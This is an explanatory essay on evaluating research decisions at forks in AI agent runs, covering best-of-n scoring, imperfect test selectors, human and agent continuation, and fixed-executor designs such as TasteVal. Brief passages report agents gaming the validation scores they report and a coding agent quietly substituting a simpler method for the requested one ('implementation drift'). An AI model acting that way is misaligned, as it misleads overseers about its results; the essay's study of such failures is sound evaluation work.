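Rewarding spread makes sense when retries use few resources, someone can check the results, and the project needs only one good one. Kernels often meet these conditions, since an engineer can test one for correctness, time it and throw it away. A final training run that uses up the whole budget doesn't meet them, because nobody will repeat it. Failures may also do harm. In the business tasks of Li and colleagues, a failed attempt can change the wrong customer's record, and a later success doesn't undo that.

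The spread may also be measurement error. If four runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score is on average about one standard deviation too high.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports both the average and the best of three runs. The best runs occasionally matched or exceeded the best human results, but scores varied greatly and many attempts failed. With both figures, readers can judge how much weight to give one good run.

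A best-of-n value is calculated as if all n attempts go to the same option, but splitting them between options may be better. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives an example with a safe action that almost always scores 0.5 and a risky one that scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With two attempts, the expected best score is about 0.50 for taking the safe action twice, about 0.44 for taking the risky one twice, and about 0.625 for trying each once.

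Waiting for the first result before choosing the next action is better still. If the safe action succeeded, trying the risky one can't lower the best score, and if it failed, the agent should play safe again. Poiani and colleagues prove that a good plan needs to take into account only the best earlier score and the state and score of the current attempt. In some tasks with many attempts, the best plan of this kind scores about 24% more than the best plan that ignores earlier results. Independent rollouts can therefore undervalue a branch if the agent would learn from its failures in the real project.

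The choice of score also affects training. Training on ordinary decision contrasts aims for the best average result. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) instead trains a model to maximise the expected best reward in a set of attempts, which keeps its outputs more diverse and helps it solve more problems.

### Who picks the best result

Counting only the best of n results requires a way to identify it. An oracle, such as a proof checker, never accepts a wrong result, but test suites and model judges can, and more attempts give them more chances to do so.

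Iyengar derives the effect exactly. Suppose a test accepts a good result with probability τ and a bad one with probability f, and the selector submits one of the accepted results at random. A single result passes the test with probability s = τq + f(1 − q), and the submitted result is good with probability

(τq / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

The second factor, the chance that at least one result passes, approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor is the share of accepted results that are real successes, and the value can't exceed it however many attempts are made. In the running example, if the test accepts every success and a tenth of the failures, the agent's limit is 0.93 for the sweep and 0.64 for the kernel. A perfect selector would bring both close to 1.

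An imperfect selector can also reverse the order of two branches, which a perfect one can't do for pass-or-fail results. The reference agent succeeds with 67.5% of kernels and 60% of sweeps. Suppose the test passes 40% of failed kernels, because their errors are subtle, but only 10% of failed sweeps. The kernel leads by 0.675 to 0.60 with one attempt, but the sweep leads by 0.92 to 0.84 with four.

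*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limit matters in practice. The researchers had models write short programs, selected those that passed a basic test suite, and then ran a much more thorough suite on them. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed only the basic tests. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

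Asking several judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting lowers the limit when it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

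A similar problem arises in machine-learning research, where an agent usually picks its best model by a validation score, measured on data it could use during the work. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing by the hidden test score instead raised the share of medal-winning entries in machine-learning competitions by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report and using the same validation data both to improve their models and to choose among them.

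In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured the loss for several search strategies on such competitions, scoring each entry by the percentage of human entries it beat. When the agent chose among independent attempts, its choice fell 6.8 points short of the best available entry, the largest loss of any strategy tested. One long session lost only 1.9 points, perhaps because the agent kept the same validation procedure throughout. Running three such sessions in parallel raised the best available entry from 69.3 to 71.8 but the submitted one only from 66.5 to 67.8, which is within the noise.

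A fork experiment should therefore select among rollouts using only the information the real project would have, then score the selected rollout on fresh data. If the experimenter picks the rollout by its hidden score, the branch gets credit for successes that the project might never have recognised.

### Selecting at every step

A selector can also choose individual actions during the work. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a stronger model choose which to carry out. On 89 terminal tasks, the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. The larger K2-Horizon rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. The agents needed 40 to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector rejected commands that had already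 failed, but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens, including the selector's.

Selecting at the end keeps one finished rollout and discards the rest. Selecting at every step changes what the agent does, so it amounts to a different continuation policy, and the rule that the order never changes no longer applies. If a selector could recognise a correct kernel among eight drafts before training starts, the agent would have a working kernel 83% of the time, and the branch would be worth 0.62, slightly more than the sweep's 0.60. Part of that score would come from the selector, so it overstates the kernel's value to the agent if the agent won't have that selector in real work.

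Bhandari and colleagues point out that their method needs only one copy of the environment because it carries out only the chosen action, whereas selection at the end needs n separate copies. This practical advantage matters for an agent on a user's own computer, but less in a fork experiment, where the experimenter has to copy the environment anyway.

### Matching the compute

Best-of-4 gives an agent four times the compute if each attempt gets the full budget. In the running example, the agent had enough compute for only one idea, so the best-of-4 value applies to a project with much more compute. Splitting the original budget among four attempts would keep the total compute the same, but the smaller budget per attempt would probably hurt the kernel more than the sweep.

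The options may also need different amounts of compute. If one kernel attempt takes as much compute as four sweeps, equal compute gives the reference agent one chance at the kernel and four at the sweep. The sweep then leads 0.97 to 0.675, although the kernel was ahead with one attempt each. Both comparisons are valid, but an experimenter has to state whether the branches got equal attempts or equal compute.

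Counting only the best of several runs can also distort comparisons between agents. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, if the median pairing's scores were normally distributed, the best of four runs would beat that pairing's average by about 0.011. That is more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages, so extra attempts alone could make the weakest pairing look like the strongest.

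TTT-Discover makes 50 rounds of 512 attempts, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare it with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. Brilliantov and colleagues gave every strategy the same model and hardware, and 24 hours. Independent attempts did well early and then slowed down, but no strategy for choosing which earlier solution to refine was significantly better by the end.

The number of attempts also has to match when an agent is compared with people. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate research papers, collected three human attempts at each of four papers and used the best as its expert score. After one week, only the best of the three participants continued. An agent given a single attempt would be compared with the best of three human attempts.

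## What is learned when people carry on?

When people carry on from the fork, the score measures what a direction is worth to researchers with human skills, habits and working time. That is the relevant score when an agent only recommends a direction and a human team does the work.

The figure depends on who takes part, because people differ in skill. In the running example, suppose every engineer on a team can run the sweep without mistakes, so it is worth 0.60 to all of them. Specialists in graphics code write a correct kernel 95% of the time and the others 20% of the time, so the kernel is worth 0.71 to a specialist and 0.15 to anyone else. If the experimenter assigns the branches to engineers at random, the kernel has the higher average value only if more than 80% of them are specialists. A report on human continuation therefore has to describe the people as carefully as it would a model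 and its harness.

### Forty-three ideas carried out by researchers

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) is the most informative study so far, and it tests whole research ideas. In it, 43 researchers carried out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out, and preferred the agent's.

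Each researcher chose some topics from a list of seven, such as factuality or coding, and received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Random assignment kept the researchers from picking the ideas that looked best. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know who or what had written the ideas, wrote four or five reviews of each project. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

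| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also scored lower in the end, but that difference is not statistically significant when each project counts once. It becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study is good evidence that the model's ideas looked better on paper than they turned out to be, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

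Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they saw that it didn't, that comparisons were missing, and that the method needed a lot of computing power. Stricter reviewing can't fully explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more, because it should have lowered the human ideas' scores just as much.

The way the ideas were chosen may also have contributed. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, points out that the model produced many candidates for the earlier study, while each human expert contributed one idea. Picking the most promising of many candidates favours ideas that look better than they are, just as an imperfect test favours kernels with subtle errors.

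### What the researchers changed

Si and colleagues wanted to test the ideas as written, so they let the researchers change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and reviewed every change. The human ideas needed 2.9 changes on average and the model's ideas needed 3.1. The researchers replaced outdated models, added stronger baselines and, in one case, removed a dataset that didn't exist.

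To save time and money, the researchers replaced human evaluation, for example by native speakers of several languages, with automatic evaluation in six ideas, all of them the model's. In at least one case, the proposed study with native speakers had been a major reason for the idea's high score on paper, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of such a study. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the main result.

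The rule against changing the method makes the comparison cleaner, but it makes the continuers less like ordinary researchers, who would repair or replace a failing method. Under this rule, an idea that is wrong in its first form but leads to a better one gets little credit. In a fork experiment, the continuer would normally be free to make such changes, so the branch value would include their benefit.

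### Can anyone judge a direction without carrying it out?

Ideas' scores before execution did little to predict their scores afterward. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement, the correlation for the model's ideas was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores once they were executed.

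Despite these figures, experts may have a moderate ability to recognise good ideas in advance. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.48 to 0.32, and with 19 ideas, 0.16 is compatible with values from about −0.32 to 0.57. Only one person carried out each idea, so a good idea could do badly because of who received it. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero even if the reviewers judge well.

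It also doesn't test forks inside a run. Each researcher began with a written proposal, not with an agent's half-finished code and results, and no two carried out competing options from the same starting point. Someone judging a fork can look at the results so far, which may make the choice easier. But two options at a fork may be much more alike than two unrelated research ideas.

### The price of a human rollout

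Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus for finishing, which came to about $2,660 per project. They also paid computing costs and $50 for each review. The 43 projects took roughly 4,400 hours of work. Detecting the ideal contrast of 0.15 between the kernel and the sweep takes about 150 rollouts of each branch. If each rollout took as long as one of these projects, a single fork would need about 31,000 hours and $800,000 in pay. A later fork would need less because less work remains. Agents cost much less than people. In TasteVal, the best model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as those of Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts.

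An experimenter also can't reset a person's memory to the moment of the fork. Someone who has finished the kernel branch knows what went wrong there and would use that knowledge in the sweep. Each person can therefore work on only one branch of a fork, so differences between people add to the noise. If every participant works on one branch from each of several forks, the experimenter can at least estimate how capable each person is and correct for it.

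Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 dropped out. One left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others had personal reasons. In a fork experiment, dropouts would bias the contrast if people gave up more often on the harder branch. Counting only the finished kernels would then make the kernel branch look better than it is.

### When the researcher dislikes the direction

Blinding can hide who proposed a direction, but the person carrying it out still has to know what the direction is. Suppose a specialist thinks the kernel is a waste of time and stops debugging early, so the chance of a correct kernel falls from 95% to 75%. The kernel's value then drops from 0.71 to 0.56, below the sweep's 0.60. The result would support the specialist's opinion, even though the kernel was the better idea.

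Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the model's ideas and 113 on the human ones. The difference could reflect less enthusiasm, simpler ideas, or greater familiarity, since the people who received the model's ideas reported knowing their topics better. Si and colleagues consider a difference of this size normal for such a small sample. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for following the original idea, so there is no sign of careless work on the model's ideas. But these ratings might not reveal whether a researcher did everything the proposal asked without spending extra time finding out why the result was poor.

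The problem is probably worse at a fork, because anyone who reads the prefix may work out what the other option was and prefer it. An experimenter can ask all participants which option they favour before assigning branches at random. If the kernel does well only among people who favoured it, motivation or relevant skill may explain the result. Si and colleagues tried to keep people motivated by offering the completion bonus and letting them keep and publish the finished project.

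### People with coding agents

Few researchers now write all their own code, so "continued by people" usually means continued by people with a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the person makes most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject, so the same agent doesn't make everyone equally productive.

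The agent's version affects the branch values too. An engineer who gets only 20% of kernels right alone might get most of them right with a good coding agent, which would reverse the verdict for that engineer. Human continuation results can therefore go out of date almost as quickly as those from models. Measuring unaided human skill would require forbidding such tools, but we would then learn little about how teams work in practice.

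Records of people taking over from an agent can't replace an experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. This suggests that Claude needs less help. It doesn't show how much better the work went after a takeover, because people step in when they think the agent is failing, and nobody sees what it would have done if left alone.

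### Agents carrying out other people's ideas

Agents can also carry out human ideas, which is much cheaper than having people carry out agents' ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in a smaller model. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, but the agents' best methods did better. Giving the agents a human idea as their first direction didn't improve their results.

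The human ideas may have been no better than the agents' own. The agents may also have carried them out badly, or moved on to other methods so soon that the starting point made no difference, as with the fast reference agent that has time to try both the kernel and the sweep. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to carry out the same ideas too.

*HARPA* (2025) offers a small check on human judgment. It presents a system that writes research proposals from the scientific literature, and experts rated these proposals as more feasible than those of an earlier system. An automated research agent then attempted each rated proposal five times, and succeeded 20 times with HARPA's and 11 times with the earlier system's. The experts were right about which set would be easier for this agent to carry out. But feasibility is only one part of a direction's worth, and the experts rated HARPA's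 proposals slightly lower for novelty.

### Asking experts which proposal is better

Human rollouts take a long time, so one shortcut is to ask experts which branch they would choose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies how well experts agree on such questions and whether models can predict their answers. TASTE is a different benchmark from TasteVal and doesn't involve running any experiments.

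A model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Based on the planned session times, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours in total, less than an average project took in the study by Si and colleagues.

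The first scores were barely useful. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments where the researcher reported strong confidence.

Both the discussions and the restriction to strong confidence were necessary. Agreement was 59% at strong confidence before the discussions, and only 49% across all confidence levels after them. The improvement also required discarding more than four-fifths of the comparisons. Experts may therefore be able to settle some forks without rollouts, but they will leave most open.

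For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another expert would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. On the 50 pairs they could check directly, agreement was 83%.

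If every pair had a right answer and two experts made mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean that each was right about 62% of the time, and 77% agreement would mean about 87%. But experts can share a mistaken belief and so agree on a wrong answer. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so its answers record what experts prefer, not which project would succeed. In the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers preferred the model's ideas until they saw the results.

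The reasons for disagreement show what running the branches could add. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and how practical the project was.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
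- In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

Rollouts could settle many disagreements of the first kind but not the second, because someone has to decide what the final score should reward before the rollouts begin. A second reading or a literature search would settle many of the rest.

### Asking a model

Models were worse than experts at predicting the preferred proposal. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

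Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since its overall accuracy was 60%, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Those 18 pairs most resemble a fork, where the options are also competing answers to one problem.

The models apparently gave too much weight to how closely each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points across models. The order of the two proposals also affected the answers. An experimenter who uses a model to judge forks should at least present the proposals in both orders and check the model's answers against some completed rollouts.

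### Comparing Claude's next step with the researcher's

Anthropic has used a model as a judge at real decision points. These came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, meaning a direction that led away from the solution before the session got back on track.

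Claude models suggested a next step after seeing only the work up to a given point in a researcher's session. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's actual next step was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and the later Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

These percentages come only from moments when the researcher's choice had gone badly, so they don't show that Claude chooses better than the researchers. Anthropic says this too, and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's step had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical of the two kinds of moment, a model would win more than half of all comparisons only if the researcher's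 choice had gone badly in over 68% of them.

The judge saw one rollout of the researcher's branch, but nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to predict how they would have turned out. It also had the solution, which may have led it to favour a suggestion that happened to point towards that solution over a sensible test that would have ruled out another cause. The judge and the contestants were all Claude models and may miss the same things. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always choose Claude's suggestion, but it doesn't show that the judge chooses the step that would have worked better.

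A fork experiment could check this on a sample of the 129 moments by comparing the researcher's step with Claude's. If the judge usually chose the step that led to better results in the experiment, Anthropic could use the judge, which takes far fewer resources, for the remaining moments with more confidence.

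## Can the agent keep the decisions while a fixed agent executes them?

When a reference agent or a person finishes a branch, they replace the later decisions of the agent being scored as well as its code. To measure how well the agent directs research, an experimenter can replace only the code by having a fixed executor implement the experiments the agent chooses.

An experiment in *ResearchGym* shows why separating decisions from execution can be useful. Some agents received a short description of the core idea from the research paper behind their task, without code or settings. Their results stayed poor, which suggests that finding the right idea was not the main obstacle. In one run, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the code meant to generate extra training data never produced any.

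### How much of the execution gap disappears

In the running example, the agent does worse than the reference agent only because it writes worse code. With an executor that codes as well as the reference agent, the agent would get the reference agent's values of 0.60 for the sweep and 0.675 for the kernel, and the execution gap would disappear.

Real agents also make poor decisions later in a run. Suppose the agent often fails to train on more text after a working kernel frees up time, so a working kernel helps it only 50% of the time instead of 75%. The sweep doesn't require a later decision like this.

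| Who decides | Who writes the code | Sweep | Kernel | Kernel minus sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | −0.47 |
| The agent | The fixed executor | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | −0.15 |
| The reference agent | The fixed executor | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 | +0.075 |

The kernel's execution gap is now 0.575. The executor closes 0.35 of it, and the remaining 0.225 comes from the agent's later decisions. Even with flawless code, the kernel would be worth only 0.50 to this agent, so the sweep would stay ahead.

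Coding doesn't account for a fixed share of the gap, since the split depends on which skill the experimenter replaces first. If the reference agent made the decisions while the agent still wrote the code, the kernel's value would rise only from 0.10 to 0.15, because good decisions add little while most of the kernels are broken. Better code would then add 0.525.

The executor's weaknesses still affect the score. Even with the reference agent making the decisions, the kernel beats the sweep only if the executor passes the earlier threshold of 80% correct kernels. If the executor can't write kernels at all, the branch is worth nothing to any agent. Every agent under test faces the same limit, but it does the most harm to agents whose best ideas are hard to build.

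### How TasteVal divides the work

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between the model under test, which they call the Researcher, and a fixed executor, Claude Opus 4.8, which they call the Coder. The Researcher can read the task files and search the web, but it can't see any experiment code. The Coder works from the Researcher's descriptions and writes reports without conclusions or suggestions. It isn't told whether a person or a model wrote a description.

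The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that isn't in the benchmark. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages from a pool ten times as large, so that a small model trained on them reaches the lowest loss. In a sample first experiment, the Researcher asks for an equal share of text from each language, specifies the order in which to take the documents, and leaves the code to the Coder.

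Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, enforce the division. One rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other checks the Coder's reports for research advice and for scores on the hidden test data. The Researcher can also ask another model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. The human experts asked it a median of 28 questions per run, compared with 4 in the model runs that used it at all.

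A rejected experiment uses no computing time, and the Researcher can rewrite it. If the Coder can't carry out a description as written, it marks the experiment failed and explains why. The run's result is the test score of one submission, normally the one the Researcher marks as official, so a failed experiment doesn't give the run a score of zero. But any computing time the experiment used still counts towards the 40-hour budget, which leaves the Researcher less time for other experiments. The published results show how many experiments per run the monitor rejected or the Researcher cancelled, but not how many the Coder failed to implement.

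### What the compute multiplier shows

TasteVal's main metric is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finishes a 40-hour run at a score the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes a 40-hour run at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 0.25.

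Twenty-four experts worked with the same Coder and budgets, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models, with six runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in final results was smaller. On average, its improvement over a naive starting solution was 1.14 times that of the expert baseline.

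Comparing a model's average with the best of about three experts favours the experts. The interval accounts for variation between tasks and between the model's runs, but not for the chance that different experts would have done better or worse. The figure for Opus 5.5 is also indirect, because once a model has passed the experts' best score, their results show only how quickly it got there. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results into expert units.

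The transcripts show which decisions can still go wrong when everyone has the same Coder. In the strongest human runs, experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied by chance, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. Older models, such as o1, often just tuned the settings of their first valid submission. At a fork, such habits would lower the value of any direction that depends on telling a small improvement from noise, even if the code were good.

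### Is this research taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results, but TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the first of these abilities. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing the mountain to climb) from tactical taste (choosing how to climb it). In those terms, TasteVal measures tactical taste.

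In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which were which. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on research design, but most lost on how much the study would teach us about an important question. The human graders didn't consistently agree on how important the questions were, and nobody carried out the proposals. Hall and Myers point out that AI research is a much cleaner field than theirs, so success on TasteVal may not carry over to theirs.

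Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge these limits. They call the AI progress forecasts they made from their results upper bounds if the choice of problems improves more slowly than the skills they measured. To test what happens without a clean measure of progress, they also withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had the scores when they set the baseline, so the test doesn't show how models and people compare when neither has them.

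The submissions were also fairly conventional. A model classified 540 of them by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature. The Coder's limits probably don't explain this, because the model also found no such component in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including rejected and failed ones. None of the experts' submissions had a new component either, which suggests the tasks may not require much invention.

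It is less clear whether efficiency gained by longer thinking should count as taste. The compute budget covers experiments but not the Researcher's thinking. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the maximum. An experimenter should therefore fix and report the reasoning effort in a fork experiment.

### How much the choice of executor matters

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs to check whether dividing the work holds a model back. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with a separate Coder, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). This shows no sign that dividing the work does harm, but a moderate effect in either direction is possible. The single agent also used a higher reasoning effort for coding than the separate Coder did.

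This check can't show how much the choice of Coder matters, because Opus 4.8 wrote the code both times. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a different Coder could change both the multipliers and their trend over time. A Researcher that codes better than Opus 4.8 must work with worse code than it would write itself, so the fixed Coder could lower its score.

Systems that implement research ideas in bulk provide more direct evidence. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the kind of work that 43 researchers did by hand in the earlier human study. Models proposed improvements to the pretraining of a 124-million-parameter language model and to a reinforcement-learning method for teaching a small model mathematics. For each idea, a coding model drafted ten sets of code changes and could revise each draft up to twice if it didn't fit the existing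 code. The system then ran the first set that fitted.

When GPT-5 wrote the code, 42 to 78% of each model's ideas produced a valid result. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, that share depended heavily on which model implemented them.

| Project | Sonnet 4.5 implements its own ideas | GPT-5 implements the same ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 84% | 42% |
| Pretraining | 90% | 78% |

Sonnet 4.5 may have been the better coder for these projects, since GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than the Claude models did of theirs. Sonnet's descriptions may also have left out details that Sonnet itself filled in correctly. Newer executors probably fail less often than these 2025 models. But an experimenter who used only GPT-5 would have seen more than half of Sonnet's reinforcement-learning ideas fail, even though Sonnet could implement most of them.

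### How to count failed implementations

Si and colleagues also used their executor to train a model to propose better ideas, and they gave an idea a score of 0 if its implementation failed. In the pretraining project, a completed idea scored 1 divided by the loss. The unchanged program had a loss of 3.255, which would score 0.307. The best idea from a separate search reached a loss of 3.141, which would score 0.318. If the implementation of an idea that good failed more than 3.5% of the time, its expected score would be lower than that of a change that always runs but doesn't affect the loss.

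The model learned to propose easy ideas. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 pretraining ideas at the start and 119 after 68 rounds. The average score rose, but the best score in each round did not. Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid complex ideas because they failed more often. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's output less varied for other reasons, so failed code may be only part of the explanation. A similar feedback loop leads an agent to stop choosing kernels because it writes them badly, but here the weakness is the executor's.

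Leaving failures out of the average causes the opposite error. Suppose half of an executor's kernels are correct, a quarter crash and a quarter contain a silent mistake. The kernel is worth 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 if every attempt counts, but 0.50 if the experimenter drops the crashed ones. Dropping the silent mistakes too would give 0.75, the value with flawless code, but the experimenter would have to detect every one.

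It is usually more realistic to treat a failure as a project team would, by falling back on the best earlier result with less compute left. A failed experiment affects a TasteVal run in roughly the same way. Reporting the failure rate for each branch shows how much of the difference between branches may come from the executor.

Some failures look like successes because the executor has quietly built something other than what it was asked to build. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) calls this implementation drift. In one case, a coding agent was asked to combine a learned model of an environment with a tree search. It hit its computing limits after 1% of the training steps and rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard method. In the running example, an executor that can't fix its kernel might call an existing library routine instead, and the kernel branch would get that routine's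 score.

TasteVal forbids such changes and requires the Coder to mark the experiment as failed instead. The executor in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* may not replace the approach either, but it chooses hyperparameters and other details and reports them. If the executor makes these choices, the score partly reflects its research judgement, and the agent gets no credit for choosing settings well.

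### Using a fixed executor at a fork

TasteVal scores whole runs, and Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each, so its multiplier doesn't show which of its choices were good. A fork experiment could use the same roles to score a single decision.

1. Let the Researcher and the Coder produce the prefix together. At the fork, save the Researcher's conversation and notes, the Coder's files and the remaining budget.
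2. Write each option as an experiment description, with enough detail that the Coder doesn't have to make research decisions.
3. Restore the saved state for each option, have the Coder carry out the description, and give the report to the agent under test.
4. Let that agent direct further experiments until the budget runs out, then score its official submission on the hidden test data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, with the Coder writing its code afresh each time.

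The descriptions in step 2 need care, because a vague one could make a good option fail. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested 13 language models on finding details missing from research ideas that an implementer would have to guess. The best model found only 9.6% of the gaps in real ideas. When the experimenters supplied the missing details, the share of ideas ready to code rose from 14% to 98%.

TasteVal's monitor did better on single experiments. It agreed with Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 descriptions they labelled, though with a sample that small its error rate could still be nearly 10%. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per run from the best human experts and only 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejected human descriptions lacked detail, and the human rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so writing for a coding agent is evidently a skill that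 people pick up with practice. If the agent under test writes the description of its preferred option, someone should bring the description of the alternative up to the same standard.

Step 5 repeats the coding because the same description can lead to different programs. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure the noise from training and scoring, but they didn't measure how much the results change when the Coder starts again from the description. Reusing one program in every rollout would hide this variation, and a chance mistake in that program would count against the option every time.

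The handover should be easier than with most other continuers. TasteVal shuts the Coder down after each experiment and restarts it for the next, so the work already passes through written descriptions, reports and saved files. This advantage is smaller if the agent wrote its own code before the fork, because the executor must then take over unfamiliar code.

A TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the difference between 0.60 and 0.45 in the example takes about 170 rollouts of each branch. That would cost roughly $96,000 if every rollout cost as much as a full run. Rollouts from forks late in a run would cost less, and for some of these forks the experimenter could also have the reference agent direct the same Coder. In the example, this would raise the kernel's value from 0.45 to 0.675 and leave the sweep's at 0.60, and the whole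 change would come from better decisions after the fork.

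## Do verdicts hold when another agent takes over the work?

A reference agent that finishes a branch starts from code, notes and reasoning that the original agent wrote before the fork. If it misreads the notes or follows mistaken reasoning in them, the branch gets a low score even when the direction is good. Reusing a verdict is also risky. If the sweep beat the kernel in one agent's runs, a developer might use that result to grade another agent that would have done better with the kernel.

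### Carrying on from another model's reasoning

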